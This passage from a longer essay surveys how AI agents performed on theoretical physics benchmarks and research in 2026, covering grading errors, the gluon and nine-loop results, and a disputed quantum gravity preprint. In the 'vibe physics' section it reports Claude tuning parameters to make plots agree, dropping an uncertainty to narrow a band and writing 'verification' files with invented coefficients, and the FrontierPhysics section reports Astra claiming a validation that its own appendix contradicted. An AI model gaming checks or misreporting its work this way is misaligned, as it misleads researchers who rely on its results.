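With search, Astra failed only one problem, which no other model solved either. The problem shows a curve and asks for a differential equation that produces it, with at most five terms and round numbers as coefficients. Such a problem is easy to write, because a computer can draw the curve for any chosen equation, but finding an equation from the curve is much harder. The accepted solution also exploits the wording of the problem. Chandra and colleagues expect that anyone who wanted to lower the agents' scores could write more problems like it. They kept this one because researchers sometimes have to work from slightly imprecise data.

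Astra initially seemed to have failed several more problems. When the contributors checked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was right in every case.

Each agent attempted the full set only once per track, so the scores are less precise than they look. The standard 95% interval for the true success rate is about 89% to 99.9% for 49 successes out of 50, and about 81% to 98% for 46 out of 50. With search, Astra solved every problem that Opus solved, plus three more. If the two were equally good, all three differences would favour the same agent about a quarter of the time, so this result doesn't establish that Astra is better.

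These intervals also assume that the 50 problems are a random sample of theoretical physics, but the organisers invited experts they knew. Some fields, such as quantum field theory, also provide more hard calculations with checkable answers than others. Some contributors had used AI tools to help solve their own problems, so the organisers can't rule out that parts of the solutions leaked into the models' training data.

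The most important limitation is that known techniques are enough to solve every problem, so an agent could get full marks without being able to invent a method. The organisers told contributors to publish any important result instead of submitting it.

### The ceiling of an expert's answer key

Chandra and colleagues write in their introduction that some models "may have already surpassed" the best humans, but in their discussion they say the agents' abilities "now match those of world experts". The second claim is safer, and a test of this kind could hardly have justified the claim that models may have surpassed the best humans.

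As with any benchmark, full marks would not show how far an agent is ahead of the experts. If the experts' answer key contains mistakes, a better agent may even lose marks for correct answers unless somebody rechecks the key. Only other measures, such as time, cost, breadth and errors found in the key, can show a lead over the experts.

If a day of an expert's work costs $500, Astra's $2.33 is about 200 times cheaper. The test is weaker evidence of an advantage in speed, because agents had up to eight hours for most problems, about an expert's working day.

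The agents most clearly exceed any individual in breadth. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems. If the most versatile physicist alive could solve ten, Astra's share would be almost five times as large. But breadth doesn't show that a machine has passed the human peak within each speciality.

The errors in the key are better evidence of that, because the contributor and Astra had both attempted the same problem and a second look settled who was right. If "several" means four, the experts would have got 46 right at the first attempt, on problems they had chosen from their own specialities, and Astra's 49 would be a small lead. But physicists may take less care over a benchmark exercise than over a paper. They might also be inclined to accept a rival answer they had just seen, although it is hard to convince yourself that a number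 with several digits is right when it isn't.

### When the marking is wrong

Errors of this kind hid much of what the models could do in older physics tests. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a project led from Yale, re-examined six benchmarks, on most of which the best models had scored poorly. For four of the six, reviewers checked all 250 questions on which the original grader had rejected the answers of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model older than Astra. The model was at fault in only 12 cases. In 143, the question or the official answer was defective, and in the other 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer.

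Some of the errors were elementary. The model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), while the official answer was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the grading program compared how the expressions were written and gave no credit. Another question, whose official answer was 33 nanoseconds, asked for an electron's time of flight without giving any distance or speed.

The reviewers were doctoral students. Two of them checked 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56, which a third review then settled. In 22 of those disagreements, one reviewer had blamed the model. Even if the third review had blamed the model in all 22, the model would have been at fault in at most 34 of the 250 cases, or about 14%.

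The corrected scores should be read more cautiously than the count of errors. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average rose from 47% to 79% after the team removed 86 of the 202 questions. The model had failed all 86 in an earlier run, so some increase was almost inevitable.

CritPt, a set of 70 research-style challenges written by physicists, shows the biggest change among the expert-written tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had reported a score of 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ansari and colleagues had enough experts to review 56 of the challenges. They found defects in 21, repaired 19 and dropped the other two.

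| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on CritPt | Challenges | Attempts averaged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 70 | 5 | 32.3% |
| Yale team, original wording | 56 | 4 | 82.6% |
| Yale team, after repairs | 54 | 4 | 87.5% |

The scores come from different sets of challenges, marked differently, so the 55-point difference is not a measured improvement. But the choice of challenges can't explain all of it. Even if the model had failed all 14 challenges that the team didn't review, its 82.6% on the other 56 would amount to 66% of the full set, twice the reported score.

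Most of the remaining gap must come from the marking. The official solutions to CritPt are secret, so the Yale reviewers derived their own, and outsiders can't compare the two sets. The reviewers were also allowed to use AI tools, which could have led them to make the same mistakes as the model. In a separate audit, Anthropic corrected 31 problem statements, and its model Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%. That supports the Yale result, although Anthropic has an interest in high scores.

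GPT-5.6 Sol's real mistakes often came at the end of otherwise good work. One question asked for the sum of three symmetry factors, which count the ways of rearranging a diagram without changing it. In all four attempts, the model found the correct factors, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals instead of the factors themselves, which sum to 192. On a question about an exploding projectile, it applied a rule about the centre of mass to the fragments' landing points, although the fragments can land at different times.

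### When every part has to be right

GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on a test that requires complete derivations. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two groups of problems based on published papers. The 63 "Reproduce" problems require deriving a known result without tools. The 43 "Discover" problems change one of the original paper's assumptions and require working out what follows. GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 68% of the Reproduce problems. It solved 74% of the Discover problems without tools and 79% with them.

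Much of the difference comes from the scoring. A PHYRD problem usually has four or five parts and counts as solved only if every part is right. On the Reproduce problems, GPT-5.6 Sol got 88.3% of the parts right on average, close to its corrected score on CritPt. If it had that chance on each of four parts independently, it would get all four right about 61% of the time (0.883^4). The actual figure is a little higher, at 68%, as expected if mistakes tend to fall in the same problems.

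PHYRD marks the argument as well as the answer. Of the 31 parts of the Reproduce problems that GPT-5.6 Sol got wrong, 20 were incomplete or unsupported, for instance because it stated a result without deriving it. A test such as TheoPhysEval, which checks only final numbers, would miss many of these gaps. Some of the failures may reflect mistakes in PHYRD's answer key, as in the benchmarks that the Yale team examined.

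Across the five models that Zhang and colleagues tested, calculation errors on the Discover problems fell from 123 to 67 when the models could use tools, but conceptual errors stayed about the same. The score on whole problems matters more for research, because a single wrong factor in the middle of a derivation can spoil the result.

### A formula for gluons

A new result has no answer key, so the same ceiling doesn't apply. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, February 2026) contains a formula that an AI model guessed.

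Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists calculate the probability of a collision's outcome from a number called a scattering amplitude. Even at "tree level", which ignores quantum corrections called loops, the amplitude for n gluons has on the order of n! terms, or 720 for six gluons and 3.6 million for ten. These terms sometimes combine into a very short expression. When two of the gluons have negative helicity (one of their two possible spin directions) and the rest have positive, a formula by Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor gives the amplitude in a single term.

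By the standard argument, the amplitude is zero when only one gluon has negative helicity. Each gluon's polarisation vector is multiplied either by another polarisation vector or by a momentum. Physicists can choose their conventions so that the product of any two polarisation vectors is zero. A term can then be nonzero only if all n polarisation vectors are multiplied by momenta, but the diagrams contribute at most n − 2 momenta, so every term is zero.

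The human authors studied a loophole in this argument. The convenient choice involves dividing by quantities that depend on the gluons' momenta, so it fails if those quantities are zero. This happens when the gluons line up in a special way they call half-collinear, which is possible only in a space-time with two dimensions of time, or if momenta can be complex numbers. No collider will therefore test the result, but it is of theoretical interest. For example, it may help explain why a simplified version of gluon theory has many classical solutions although its tree diagrams had seemed to give almost nothing.

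The authors worked out the amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand. Apart from standard factors, they consist of signs. If s₁₂ is +1 or −1 depending on the momenta of gluons 1 and 2, and similarly for other pairs, then

three gluons: s₁₂

four gluons: ½(s₂₃s₄₁ + s₁₂s₃₄)

The expression for five gluons has eight terms, and the one for six has 32.

According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro then found much simpler forms for the case where one negative gluon decays into positive ones. From their pattern, it proposed a formula for any number n of gluons. The formula is a product of n − 2 factors, each equal to 0 or 1, with an overall sign. For six gluons, four factors replace 32 terms. An internal version of GPT-5.2 worked on the problem for about 12 hours, reached the same formula and wrote a proof.

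Guevara and colleagues checked by hand that the formula satisfies the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method that builds each amplitude from smaller ones. They also tested it against general rules such as Weinberg's soft theorem, which governs how an amplitude behaves as one gluon's energy falls to zero. In the four-gluon expression above, for example, as gluon 4's energy falls to zero, conservation of momentum makes s₂₃ equal to s₁₂, and the expression becomes s₁₂ × ½(s₄₁ + s₃₄). This is the three-gluon amplitude multiplied by the factor the theorem requires.

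The machine found the pattern and the first proof after people had chosen the problem and calculated the first cases. Nima Arkani-Hamed of the Institute for Advanced Study, who had been curious about these processes for about fifteen years, praised the result in a comment that OpenAI published. He added that finding simple formulas had always been fiddly, and that he had long thought computers might automate it. Nobody knows how long the human authors would have needed to see the pattern themselves, so we can't tell from this result how far ahead the machine was.

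*Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) soon extended the work to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) still derived zero for the general case but cited the new results for the half-collinear exception.

### Nine loops

A calculation from September 2026 allows a more direct comparison with a human record. Physicists make a tree-level prediction more accurate by adding loops, each far harder to calculate than the last. Most calculations stop at two or three loops, and the most precise predictions in particle physics use five.

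Theorists can go further in planar N=4 super-Yang–Mills theory, a relative of gluon theory that doesn't describe the real world but whose extra symmetry makes calculations easier. Dixon and Li (2026), in *Eight loop form factors, amplitudes and patterns in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory*, give eight loops as the record for the theory's six-gluon amplitude. Lance Dixon of SLAC in California and his collaborators reached eight in 2023 and then began trying for nine.

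Matt von Hippel, a science writer who used to work on amplitudes, challenged AI companies to do it on a budget an academic could afford. On his blog, 4gravitons, he traces the idea to a June conference in Dixon's honour, where the physicist Anastasia Volovich proposed nine loops as the standard for judging any "AI takeover" of the field. Two physicists at Anthropic took up the challenge, and von Hippel described what happened in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, a guest article that Anthropic published on 25 September.

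The prompts, which Peter Woit quotes in *Some HEP-TH News*, gave Claude very little guidance. The staff first asked Claude which of the proposed problems it was most likely to solve, then named the calculation in one sentence. After that, they mostly told it to keep going.

Claude used a method called the bootstrap, which Dixon's group had developed. It starts from the most general answer that the theory allows, with unknown coefficients, and uses physical conditions to fix them. As a small example, suppose the answer must have the form a + bx + cx². If it must be zero at x = 0, then a = 0. If it must be the same for x and −x, then b = 0. If it must also equal 3 at x = 1, then c = 3. These conditions give the answer 3x² without a direct calculation.

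ITHome's *Anthropic Claude 刷新物理学世界纪录*, a Chinese news report, says that Claude did the calculation in two ways. One applied the bootstrap directly to the amplitude. The other started with a simpler quantity called a form factor and translated it into the amplitude using antipodal duality, a symmetry that Dixon's team had also used to reach eight loops. At nine loops, the form factor had 1.85 million unknown coefficients, too many to fit in the computer's memory. Claude cut these to 76,000 by using the duality to guess part of the answer in advance and by applying other symmetries. It then solved the equations in whole numbers, which avoids rounding errors, and could repeat the work with different large prime numbers as a check.

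The work took several days and cost between one and two thousand dollars for each route. Dixon received the result on 1 September and confirmed it after two weeks of checking.

Claude passed the human record, doing in days what the record holders had not managed in more than two years. But the record holders had not made an all-out effort in that time. Kyle Cranmer, a colleague of Dixon's, wrote that he wished the group had had the time and resources to put into it. The physicist Song He and two colleagues in China also released core data for nine loops on 17 September. They had built the framework themselves and used GPT-6 for some of the constraints. As with the Yang–Mills proof, the machine seems to have provided expert labour that was in short supply.

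Claude has since done at least one other long calculation of this kind. According to *Claude решил задачу по физике чёрных дыр* (2026), Claude found a coefficient, which physicists had lacked since 2003, that determines whether a transition related to black-hole formation is abrupt or gradual. The result is still a preprint and has not had independent review.

Woit and Dixon both point out that none of the nine-loop work needed a new method. Further progress probably will need one. One slice of the answer grew about 18-fold, from 1.67 billion terms at eight loops to more than 30 billion at nine. At that rate, it would have about 10 trillion terms at eleven loops.

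## Whole research projects and the choice of questions

People had already chosen the question and worked out the method when Claude calculated nine loops, and the same is true of nearly every other task at which AI systems have matched the best physicists. A whole project also involves picking a method, noticing when it is failing, deciding which results matter and defending them in a paper. Agents are much less reliable at this work, and physicists still choose almost all the questions.

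### Fifty-six projects, repeated by machines

In *FrontierPhysics*, Bingran You, Wenjun Ke and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research projects, from reading the literature to writing the paper. They asked physicists to turn their own past projects into tasks. Of 182 submissions, they accepted 56, written by 42 physicists. The subjects range from ion traps to dark energy, and each original project took at least two weeks. An agent gets a brief that sets the goal but not the method, like one a supervisor might give a new student. It then has up to ten hours to do the research, submit numerical results and write a paper.

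One task concerns a row of strontium atoms driven by a laser. As the laser's frequency changes, the atoms switch from a disordered state to a regular pattern, and the agent has to find the critical point where this happens. It can take measurements on a simulated apparatus that holds at most three atoms. From these it has to build a model, simulate longer rows and extrapolate. The strength of the pattern in the middle of the row, σ, depends on the length L, but at the critical point the quantity

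σ / sin(π/(L + 2))^(1/8)

is the same for all lengths, so curves for different lengths cross there. The simpler rule for a system without ends, σ × L^(1/8), gives the wrong crossing. Between lengths 7 and 11, the correct factor grows by 4.6% and the simpler one by 5.8%. GPT-6 Astra failed this task in all three of the runs that physicists reviewed. It misunderstood the effect of the open ends, never calibrated the apparatus, and took more measurements than a real one would allow.

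A run passes only if both its numbers and its paper are good enough. A program compares the numerical results with reference values that the agent never sees. GPT-5.6 Sol then reads the paper and the record of the agent's work and grades both against a list of criteria, many of them written by the physicist who did the original project. Some criteria are "blockers", which a run must meet for its science to be valid. The others measure quality, and a high score on them can't make up for a wrong number or a failed blocker.

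| Model | All numbers right, one attempt | Full pass, one attempt | Full pass at least once in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.8% | 27.4% | 44.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.3% | 23.2% | 30.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.2% | 9.5% | 17.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.5% on the repaired CritPt challenges, which pose well-defined problems, but it passed only 7.1% of its attempts at whole projects. The top two models' scores have margins of error of six or seven percentage points, so Opus 5.5's lead over Astra may be due to chance. The progress since Opus 5 is clearer, because Opus 5.5 passed almost three times as often.

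Repeated attempts helped less than they would have if each attempt had the same independent chance of success. In that case, three attempts would have raised Opus 5.5 to 62% and Astra to 55%. The actual figures are lower because an agent that fails a project once usually fails it again.

### Checking a ruler against itself

To find out why agents fail, physicists read the records of 168 Astra runs done at a slightly lower effort setting. Of these, 143 had failed the grading, often for several reasons. The physicists found weak rigour in 48% of the failed runs, poor physical judgement in 34%, poor use of the literature in 27%, and misread or neglected instructions in 26%. Ignorance of physics and faulty code were less of a problem.

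A typical lapse of rigour is circular self-verification, in which an agent checks a result with a method that relies on the same mistaken assumption. Measuring a table twice with a ruler that is a centimetre short gives the same wrong length both times, which looks like confirmation. In a task about how a polymer scatters radiation, Astra kept an incorrect rule for a plus or minus sign and adjusted other parameters to compensate. It then claimed to have validated the model, although it had recorded in its own appendix that the problem remained. In another task, it checked its conclusions with the same model that had produced them.

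Astra also failed to test its methods on data in which they should find nothing. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, and astronomers use that distance as a standard length. Astra wrote software to measure it, but the software returned a precise answer even for test data that didn't contain the pattern, so its answer for real data deserves little trust.

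Poor judgement usually meant missing what mattered in practice. In one task Astra correctly solved the equations for the electric field in an ion trap, but didn't connect the depth of the trap with the loss of ions in an experiment. In another, it looked for sources of error in an experiment on highly excited atoms and left out the decay of those atoms, which a specialist would think of at once.

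### No human score to compare

These pass rates don't show whether agents are above or below the human peak, because nobody gave physicists the same tasks under the same ten-hour limit. The original projects took an average of about 270 calendar days each, but the contributors reported a little over 8,000 hours of work in total, or roughly 143 hours per project. That is about 14 times the agents' limit, and a good physicist with only ten hours per task might well pass fewer than 27% of them.

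The original authors would probably do much better, but they know which route worked, and their criteria favour it. In one task, the author had asked for a more general method, but Astra usually reached the answer through a special symmetry argument. Two of its three runs failed, although it passed every numerical test.

As a check on the criteria, the reviewing model also graded the authors' own papers or manuscripts, which scored 96.2% on average. This average is not comparable with the pass rates because it covers only 33 tasks and only the criteria that apply to a manuscript, and because an agent fails if it misses a single blocker.

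Nine of Astra's 143 failures came from mistakes in the task or the grading, and correcting them raises its pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%. The share of mistakes is far smaller than in the older benchmarks the Yale team examined. But FrontierPhysics's contributors and organisers judged the errors, and they may be slower than outsiders to find fault with their own tasks.

A second benchmark showed a similar weakness in slightly older models. *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (Mao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) posed 50 questions drawn from published studies, mostly about the effects of extremely short or intense laser pulses. Claude Opus 5, the best of seven models, answered fully in 32.7% of attempts, and in all three attempts on only 18% of questions. It met 85.6% of the criteria for setting up the problem, but only 52.8% of those for explaining the physical mechanism. An AI model graded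 these answers too, and experts who checked a sample agreed with 82% of its individual judgements.

### A professor and a tireless student

An expert can make up for much of this weakness. In December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard professor who specialises in quantum field theory, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a project as if the model were a second-year graduate student. He describes the project in *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), an article he wrote for Anthropic, Claude's maker. His rules allowed him to give written instructions but not to edit files or supply his own calculations.

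The project concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from a collision between an electron and a positron. At one value of the C-parameter, the usual approximation breaks down. Physicists normally add up a series of terms and stop after the first few, but near this value the later terms are too large to ignore. A simple series shows the difficulty:

e^(−x) = 1 − x + x²/2 − x³/6 + …

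At x = 5, the first four terms add up to about −12.3, while the whole series adds up to 0.007. Resummation corrects this error by finding the combined effect of the largest terms throughout the series.

Schwartz first asked several leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, and they all failed. He then had them draw up a plan of 102 smaller tasks, which Claude worked through one at a time. After three days Claude had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft that looked professional.

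When Schwartz read the draft closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make its plots agree instead of looking for the errors. For one plot, it had dropped a source of uncertainty because including it made the band look too wide, and then smoothed the curve. Claude also wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper.

The worst error was in the formula that all the later results depended on. Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz needed hours to work out what was wrong, but once he told Claude which part to derive again, it corrected the formula and everything that followed.

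He also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. They caught some of Claude's mistakes, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent physicists, perhaps because the models learned from much the same literature.

The paper took two weeks, more than 110 drafts and 50 to 60 hours of Schwartz's time. He estimates that the work would have taken one to two years with a student, or three to five months alone. At 2,000 working hours a year, three to five months is about 500 to 830 hours, so Claude reduced Schwartz's labour by a factor of roughly 9 to 15. These are one physicist's estimates for a problem he chose because he was confident he could solve it. But the paper contains a new factorisation theorem, a rule for splitting such a calculation into simpler parts, and other physicists have begun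 comparing its predictions with data.

If Shockley was right that a scientist's output is the product of several abilities, we should expect this result. An agent that calculates quickly but checks badly produces little of value alone, but it can produce a great deal when an expert does the checking.

### How physicists worked by late 2026

The models have improved considerably since then, and several leading theorists now use them routinely. Edward Witten has credited Claude Opus in recent papers, according to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026). Juan Maldacena uses OpenAI's models for calculations and literature searches, and says more and more physicists find AI helpful with calculations that used to be too long.

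Andreas Karch, who dismissed the Yang–Mills proof as tidying up, runs agents around the clock. One of the faulty answers Astra found in TheoPhysEval was his. He now has Astra check one of his old papers a day, and says it finds something to comment on in nearly all of them. OpenAI gives him his subscription for free. A Turkish physicist reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 had reproduced the core of his doctoral thesis in 10 hours. The work had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculations. The model may have seen his results during training.

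Katrina Miller of the New York Times found more anxiety. Janna Levin, an astrophysicist at Barnard College, told Miller that she wants to finish her current work before an AI system does, and that she says little about it in case somebody types the idea into a model. Igor Klebanov of Princeton said that his students talk to AI practically day and night.

In all these accounts, people still choose what to work on. Andrew Strominger picked the gluon problem for OpenAI's model because physicists had tried hard to solve it and failed, but understood it well enough to state it clearly, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). Somebody also had to decide that gravitons were the right next step. The model then needed little more than a prompt to repeat the research for gravitons, and it produced 110 pages in about a day, according to the podcast Latent Space.

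Schwartz's experience also suggests that faster calculation shifts the difficulty to other parts of research. By March he was using AI for all his research and usually had four or five projects under way. But he had moved on to more ambitious problems, and most of his attempts at them failed, so he wasn't publishing a paper every two weeks.

### What is taste?

Agents are still worse at choosing an important problem, or seeing when to change direction, than at solving problems with checkable answers, according to *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), a Russian report on TheoPhysEval. Schwartz considers the models very creative but thinks they lack taste. He writes that they "simply lack a sense of which paths might be fruitful before walking them".

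Physicists disagree about how long this will last. *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026) describes a March meeting of the American Physical Society at which Schwartz predicted that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years. He based this partly on the models' growing number of parameters, which is a poor measure of ability at physics. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, replied that asking good questions is the essence of physics and that so far only humans can do it. But both men independently suggested that AI might learn to do so within a decade.

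Ginsberg mainly argued that language models give the consensus answer, while the best physicists give a different one. This is a good description of a model that only imitates text, but not of systems that learn from results, as AlphaGo Zero did. Feedback on a research question comes far more slowly than the result of a game of Go, though, so how soon machines acquire taste in questions may depend on finding a faster signal to train them on.

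It also depends on what taste is. Schwartz regards it as a product of experience, like a carpenter's judgement of wood. If so, agents might acquire it by working through thousands of projects, including many failures, which published papers seldom describe. But Sinatra and colleagues found that the timing of physicists' most-cited papers is random, which suggests that physicists' choice of problems doesn't steadily improve with experience. Taste might still develop during graduate school, before most of the papers in that study, or older physicists might choose better problems but have less energy to pursue them.

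Taste could instead be a **separate ability** that some people have from the start and that more skill at calculation doesn't provide. The stability of Q over physicists' careers fits this idea, although Q also includes technical skill and reputation. If taste is separate, agents could keep improving at calculation for years without getting better at choosing questions.

The third possibility is that taste is partly **agreement among humans**. Chua observes that the speakers in Denver seemed to mean questions that humans find interesting. If human interest is the standard, a machine can match human taste but can't surpass it. But taste can't be only agreement, because some questions lead to successful predictions or to solutions to other problems, regardless of how popular they were at first.

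Several tests could help to separate these explanations:

- Train a model only on papers published before 2010, then ask it to rank the open questions of that year. If its choices proved more fruitful than those of experienced physicists at the time, taste would be learnable from the written record.
- Ask physicists from rival schools, such as string theory and loop quantum gravity, to rate the same unsigned proposals. If they agreed within each school but not between schools, much of their taste would be convention.
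- Compare successive models at calculation and at choosing questions. If calculation improved and choice didn't, that would favour a separate ability.

FrontierPhysics can't settle the matter, because its authors supplied all the questions. They also classified the failures of only one model, so we can't yet tell whether physical judgement improves as the pass rate rises.

A preprint that Nathaniel Craig released in October shows how AI might change human choices in the meantime. Craig, a particle theorist spending a year at OpenAI, wrote about how to put the weak nuclear force on a lattice of points, a problem that has troubled physicists for fifty years. He had apparently never written about lattice theory before, as Woit points out in *AI and Chiral Fermions*. The preprint cites nearly 60 papers with proposals for solving the problem, and Craig chose to extend one from 1998 that few people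 had pursued. The AI, Astra, then led the work on the proof. Craig might never have made that choice without a machine to supply the expertise he lacked. Woit hadn't checked the details of the preprint when he wrote about it.

### A quantum theory of gravity?

Venkatesa Chandrasekaran of Stanford, who also works for OpenAI, made the most ambitious claim so far on 25 November 2026, when he released a proposed quantum theory of gravity. He developed it with Astra over several months, using about 400 million tokens (the small units of text that language models process), compared with 36 million for Schwartz's project.

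General relativity treats gravity as the curvature of space-time. When physicists apply the usual methods of quantum theory to small ripples in a fixed space-time, their more precise calculations give infinities they can't remove in the usual way. *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) starts instead with a finite region called a causal diamond. It contains every event that a signal can pass through on its way from one chosen event to a later one. Paths of light form its boundary.

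He first solves part of Einstein's equations on that boundary, which leaves fewer quantities that can vary freely. He then converts the classical relations between these quantities into quantum ones and constructs the possible states of the region. To describe a larger region, he joins diamonds together and adds up the contributions from every state on their shared boundary.

Chandrasekaran claims that these sums are finite. His example is the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, for which he gets a finite answer, although expanding in powers of Newton's constant before adding up would give infinity. This is mathematically possible, as a simple integral demonstrates:

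∫₀^∞ dk / ((1 + k)(1 + gk)) = ln(1/g) / (1 − g)

For g = 0.01, the answer is about 4.65. An expansion in powers of g starts by setting g to zero inside the integral. That leaves ∫₀^∞ dk/(1 + k), which is infinite.

He also claims that a causal diamond of limited size has a finite number of independent quantum states. He uses this theory to recover the standard formula for a black hole's entropy, a known correction to it, and Einstein's equations at large scales with their first quantum corrections.

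These checks are important, since a theory that failed them would be wrong. But the answers were available to both the author and the model in advance, and Schwartz's experience shows that a model may adjust a calculation until it agrees with the expected result. Agreement with the known correction to the entropy is therefore convincing only if the derivation is sound, and somebody has to follow its steps to check that.

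The preprint has obvious gaps. It describes gravity without matter, and part of its argument that suitable states exist relies on a step labelled heuristic in a footnote, according to Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica*. It also makes no predictions that are measurable at present, and there is no Lean proof to check.

One technical critic, whose objections appear in the Russian article *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026), argues that finite answers are not enough. In general relativity, the laws don't depend on how we label points in space and time. The critic says that the preprint assumes this property as an axiom without proving that a consistent theory can satisfy all its axioms together. An appendix does give an argument that the preprint's version of gravity satisfies a set of axioms, so the dispute may depend on whether that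 argument is complete. The critic also says that the preprint doesn't show that the method leads to only one set of quantum laws.

Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London wrote that the paper doesn't come close to a quantum theory of gravity and solves none of the serious problems, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*. He also asked Claude to review it, and Claude listed more than ten problems. Oppenheim is an expert on the subject, but he supports a rival theory. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer objects that the paper has no testable hypotheses and overlaps with published ideas.

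Woit calls the paper worthless and a publicity stunt, mostly because he has seen thousands of papers with similar claims about quantum gravity and none has been confirmed. That is a good reason to expect this one to fail too, but it doesn't identify an error. Nirmalya Kajuri, another physicist, is more sympathetic and points out that the paper contains work that would once have taken years.

Even if the theory is right, a machine won't have chosen the research. At an OpenAI event in October, Chandrasekaran explained how he works, using a different project as his example. According to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026), he said that the scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges whether the answers matter, while agents develop calculations, explore alternatives and review the arguments.

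### No accepted breakthrough led by an agent

By early December 2026, physicists had not accepted any major discovery in which an agent chose the question and led the work. The best-known candidates fall short in different ways:

| Result | Who chose the question | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Gluon formula | Strominger and colleagues | The authors checked it by hand; it mainly interests specialists |
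| Nine-loop amplitude | Physicists, as a challenge to AI | Dixon confirmed it; it needed no new method |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | A prize committee, then OpenAI | A committee confirmed the statement of the theorem; critics dispute its importance |
| Weak force on a lattice | Craig | Preprint |
| Quantum gravity | Chandrasekaran | Preprint with serious objections |

The gluon formula is perhaps the strongest candidate for a discovery by AI. Alex Lupsasca, a co-author who works at OpenAI, calls it the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. Strominger is less sure how much difference the AI made. He said the physicists might have found the trick the next day, or might never have found it.

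In December 2025, Stephen Hsu announced that *Physics Letters B* had published a paper whose central idea came from GPT-5. Woit reports in *Theoretical Physics Slop* that Oppenheim examined the paper and concluded that the idea was wrong. A commenter on Woit's blog thought "nonsense" was too harsh a word, but agreed that GPT still lacked originality. Publication in a journal therefore isn't enough to count as acceptance, especially when reviewers face more and more papers that look technically competent.

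The lack of an accepted breakthrough is only weak evidence about what agents can do. The models that match experts at calculation are a few months old, and physicists often take years to accept an important idea. Few people have given an agent a large budget and told it to choose its own problem in physics. Until more people do, it will be hard to tell whether agents can't find good questions or have rarely had the chance to look.

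## Speed, copies and memory

Even if no AI system ever has better ideas than a top physicist, AI could still get far more physics done. Only one of Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence, the better mind, needs deeper insight. The other two need only more speed or greater numbers.

In *Speed superintelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Pablo starts with a typical human mind and supposes it runs faster. That sets a low standard for physics, since a typical person might not discover general relativity in a thousand years. A better comparison would give a top physicist more time or equally good colleagues.

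### A career in eleven months

According to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the laws of physics permit minds that think tens of thousands, and perhaps billions, of times faster than people. Current models have a much smaller speed advantage.

The physicists who contributed to FrontierPhysics had spent about 143 working hours on each original project. When You and colleagues tested agents on these projects, the median attempt took Claude Opus 5.5 about two hours and GPT-6 Astra about one, roughly 70 and 140 times less. But most attempts failed. Opus 5.5 made 168 attempts, averaging 2.4 hours each, and passed 46, so each pass took about 9 hours of running time and cost about $100. That is still about 16 times faster than the physicists, although the projects it passed may have been easier than average.

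Token counts give a rough estimate of speed on single calculations. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that the Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, which is about 41 per second for each agent if all 10,000 ran throughout. In the test by Chandra and colleagues, Astra wrote about 18,400 tokens per problem. At 41 tokens per second, it would spend about seven and a half minutes on a problem that can take an expert a whole day, making it about 60 times faster. This is only a guess, because the Navier–Stokes agents used a different model and some problems require slow numerical programs.

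Even at ten times human speed, a machine would do ten careers' worth of work in the 80,000 hours a physicist might work in one. It could also run day and night. In the 8,760 hours of a year, it would do 87,600 hours' worth of work, so it would finish a human career in eleven months.

Speed might also improve judgement. A physicist gets about four lessons in choosing research programmes over a career. Working ten times as fast could raise that to forty, provided that finding out whether a choice was good takes more thinking and not waiting for an experiment.

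The whole project speeds up less than its fastest part. If a share f of the work goes s times as fast, the project as a whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If 90% of the work in a project goes ten times as fast, the whole project goes 5.3 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast machine could not raise that above 10. In Schwartz's project, the slow part was the 50 to 60 hours he spent instructing and checking Claude. In particle physics, a single analysis can occupy a person for years. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) similarly predicts that if agents cut the technical work to months, ideas and human review will limit the pace.

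### Nine more Balabans

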